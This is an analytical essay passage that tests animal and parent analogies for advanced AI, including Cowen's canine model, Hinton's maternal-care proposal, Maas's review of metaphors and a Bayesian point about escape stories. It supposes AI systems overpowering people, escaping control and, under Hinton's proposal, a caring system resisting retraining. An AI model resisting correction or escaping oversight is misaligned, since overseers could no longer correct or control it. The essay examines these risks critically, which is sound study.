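Unlike a dog, an AI system may also understand how and why people made it. *Quick takes* imagines a system that has learned, from a huge record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts, to think exactly as he did. Because von Neumann was so clever, the system might soon notice that it isn't human and that strangers are trying to use it for their own purposes. It might then consider what it really wants before deciding whether to help them. So even if developers taught a system to reason exactly like someone they trusted, it could reach conclusions that person never would, because it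 might start from different motives.

AI systems may come to exceed human ability generally, and this difference weakens the animal comparisons most. Stories about captive animals provide no direct evidence about that case. *Quick takes* argues that the first theory of how artificial minds work will face its real test only when a system is able to overpower people. First theories often fail outside the conditions in which scientists checked them. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but turned out to be wrong at very high energies. Physicists had time to correct it, but people might not have time to correct a mistaken theory of artificial minds after losing control of a superintelligence.

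This argument is strongest if the ability to overpower people arrives suddenly. If it arrives gradually, developers will see systems that can resist a little before any that can resist successfully, and they can revise their theories in between. Sam Marks, in another comment on Byrnes's post, was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than humans. He worried about far smarter systems, which developers would align in a laboratory and then release into a world where people could monitor few of their interactions.

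### Dogs, babies and mothers

In some comparisons the weaker party does rather well. In Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen says that babies and dogs already manipulate humans with superhuman skill. People give dogs toys, clothes and advanced surgery, even though dogs scratch their sofas. Cowen suggests that chatbots could follow the same path. People would spread the most pleasing ones by recommending them to friends, and very smart systems would learn from dogs how to be loved. Both sides would benefit, and he asks why people who fear AI assume that there could be no gains from trade.

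Cowen explains that friendly dogs became common because people helped the dogs they liked reproduce. His comparison therefore holds only if people keep deciding which AI systems to copy, and whether they will keep that control is one of the things in dispute.

A system that people select for being lovable also may not accept correction. Affection can make correction harder, because owners are slow to restrain an animal they adore. And trade lasts only while each side has something the other wants. Tractors replaced horses in most of their jobs, even though people weren't hostile to horses.

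The comparison looks less attractive if the machines are the owners and we are the dogs. A dog can get its owner to take it for a walk, but it can't stop the owner from having it spayed. It has influence over its owner but no control, because it gets its way only when the owner is willing.

#### Hinton's proposal

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton proposed that people should try to make AI systems care about them as a mother cares for her baby. A crying baby can get a far more intelligent adult out of bed, which shows that a superior mind can be devoted to a weaker one and doesn't always dominate it.

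A mother's care for her baby comes from inherited drives, which evolved because children were more likely to survive if their mothers looked after them. The baby's helplessness alone doesn't produce that care, since most adults can sleep while other people's babies cry. An AI system has no such evolutionary history, so its developers would have to build the care into it.

Nobody knows exactly what developers would have to supply. Byrnes guesses that the part of human nature responsible for compassion would take up only a few hundred lines of simplified computer code, but says nobody knows what those lines are. Training on people's ratings wouldn't necessarily reveal them, because the ratings reflect adults' preferences, which are quite different from the drives people are born with. Belrose and Pope emphasise that these innate drives are relatively simple. Sotala guesses they meant that researchers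 who can experiment on an AI system and look inside it would find simple drives relatively easy to reproduce.

Sam Marks raised another problem with relying on human experience. He thinks people learn to value cooperation partly because they live among others of similar ability. AI systems will deal with many other AI systems, so the same influence might lead them to care about one another and not about us.

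Premise 1 applies to care as much as to any other aim. Training that rewards a system for comforting people could lead it to care about their welfare or about looking comforting.

If the proposal to give AI systems a mother's care for her child worked, people would be safe but not in control. A mother takes scissors away from her toddler even when the toddler objects. She would also refuse a drug that would make her stop loving her child, even if the child asked her to take it. A system that cared as strongly might resist retraining because it would expect to look after people less well afterwards. It would therefore also need to want to accept correction, which is not usually part of a mother's care for her child.

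Hinton could fairly answer that he isn't offering a way to keep control of powerful AI. But then he accepts the worry that it will be hard to control, and relies on the AI's aims to make it safe.

### How comparisons steer policy

People compare AI to many things besides animals. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 comparisons, including a brain, an alien, a tool, a slave, a weapon, electricity and "autocomplete on steroids". He says such metaphors affect policy at five stages, influencing which technologies people invent, which effects researchers study, which problems reach lawmakers, how lawmakers understand those problems, and how courts apply the law.

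In one lawsuit, for example, artists' lawyers called image generators sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Critics replied that a generator is more like an inspector who measures every picture and keeps none of them. The choice of analogy matters because storing copies looks much more like copyright infringement than measuring pictures does.

The effect of a metaphor can be modest, however. Maas describes a 2011 study in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". The "beast" group was more inclined to recommend tougher law enforcement, and the "virus" group put more emphasis on measures like those in public health. But most people in both groups preferred law enforcement.

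Different animal comparisons suggest different policies. Someone who thinks of AI as a caged tiger will want stronger containment, while someone who thinks of it as a breed of dog will ask who is breeding it. Müller and colleagues' comparison with resistant bacteria suits their call for central control over copying, and Boudry's comparison with computer viruses suits his plan to hunt down whatever escapes. Each policy seems natural to someone who has accepted the comparison behind it, which is a reason to examine the comparison first.

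Maas writes that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable when the metaphor only draws attention to something, but an argument based on a metaphor can be wrong. The argument that AI systems will obey us because dogs do holds only if the causes of a dog's obedience are also present in AI.

#### Who is responsible

In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to the phrase "human-AI co-evolution". She dislikes biological metaphors for any system that people engineer, because she thinks engineering gives people a different kind of responsibility from any they have towards real evolution.

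Her objection applies to some of the animal comparisons more than to others. Nobody designed Travis, so after his attack people asked who had kept him and who had allowed it. If a company describes its escaped agent as "feral", the word can make the escape sound like a natural event, even though the company chose the agent's training, gave it tools and connected it to a network. Calling an AI system "domesticated" hides the company's role much less, because people also shape domestic animals through breeding.

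Bryson's point is about blame, and it doesn't show that engineers can predict what they build. Even if training a model is more like growing something than building it, as Amodei says, developers can still be responsible for the results. If they can't predict what a system will do, they have more reason to be careful about what they connect it to.

### Why a comparison gives no probability

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will lose control of a powerful AI system, and then hears that Fu Manchu, an orangutan in Nebraska, picked his lock in the 1960s. The story should raise that estimate only if it was more likely to occur in a world where developers will lose control than in one where they won't. Fu Manchu would have picked his lock in either world, so by itself the story should leave the estimate at 10%.

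A story about an ape escaping from a zoo might lead someone to revise their estimate of the risk that an AI system escapes control, if that estimate relied on an assumption the story refutes, such as that a captive must be more intelligent than its keepers to get out. The new estimate would have to be based on facts about AI systems, such as how often they try to get past a safeguard and how quickly people notice. Counting zoo escapes wouldn't help, because there is no reason to think that AI systems escape at the same rate as apes. Hopeful comparisons have the same limit. A mother's devotion to her child shows that a stronger mind can serve a weaker one, but it doesn't make it likely that a company will manage to build such a mind.

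Darwin used his own comparison with domestic animals in this limited way. In an 1860 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that breeders' results, together with the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He thought that was enough to justify trying the idea, and then looked at how many facts about living things it could explain.
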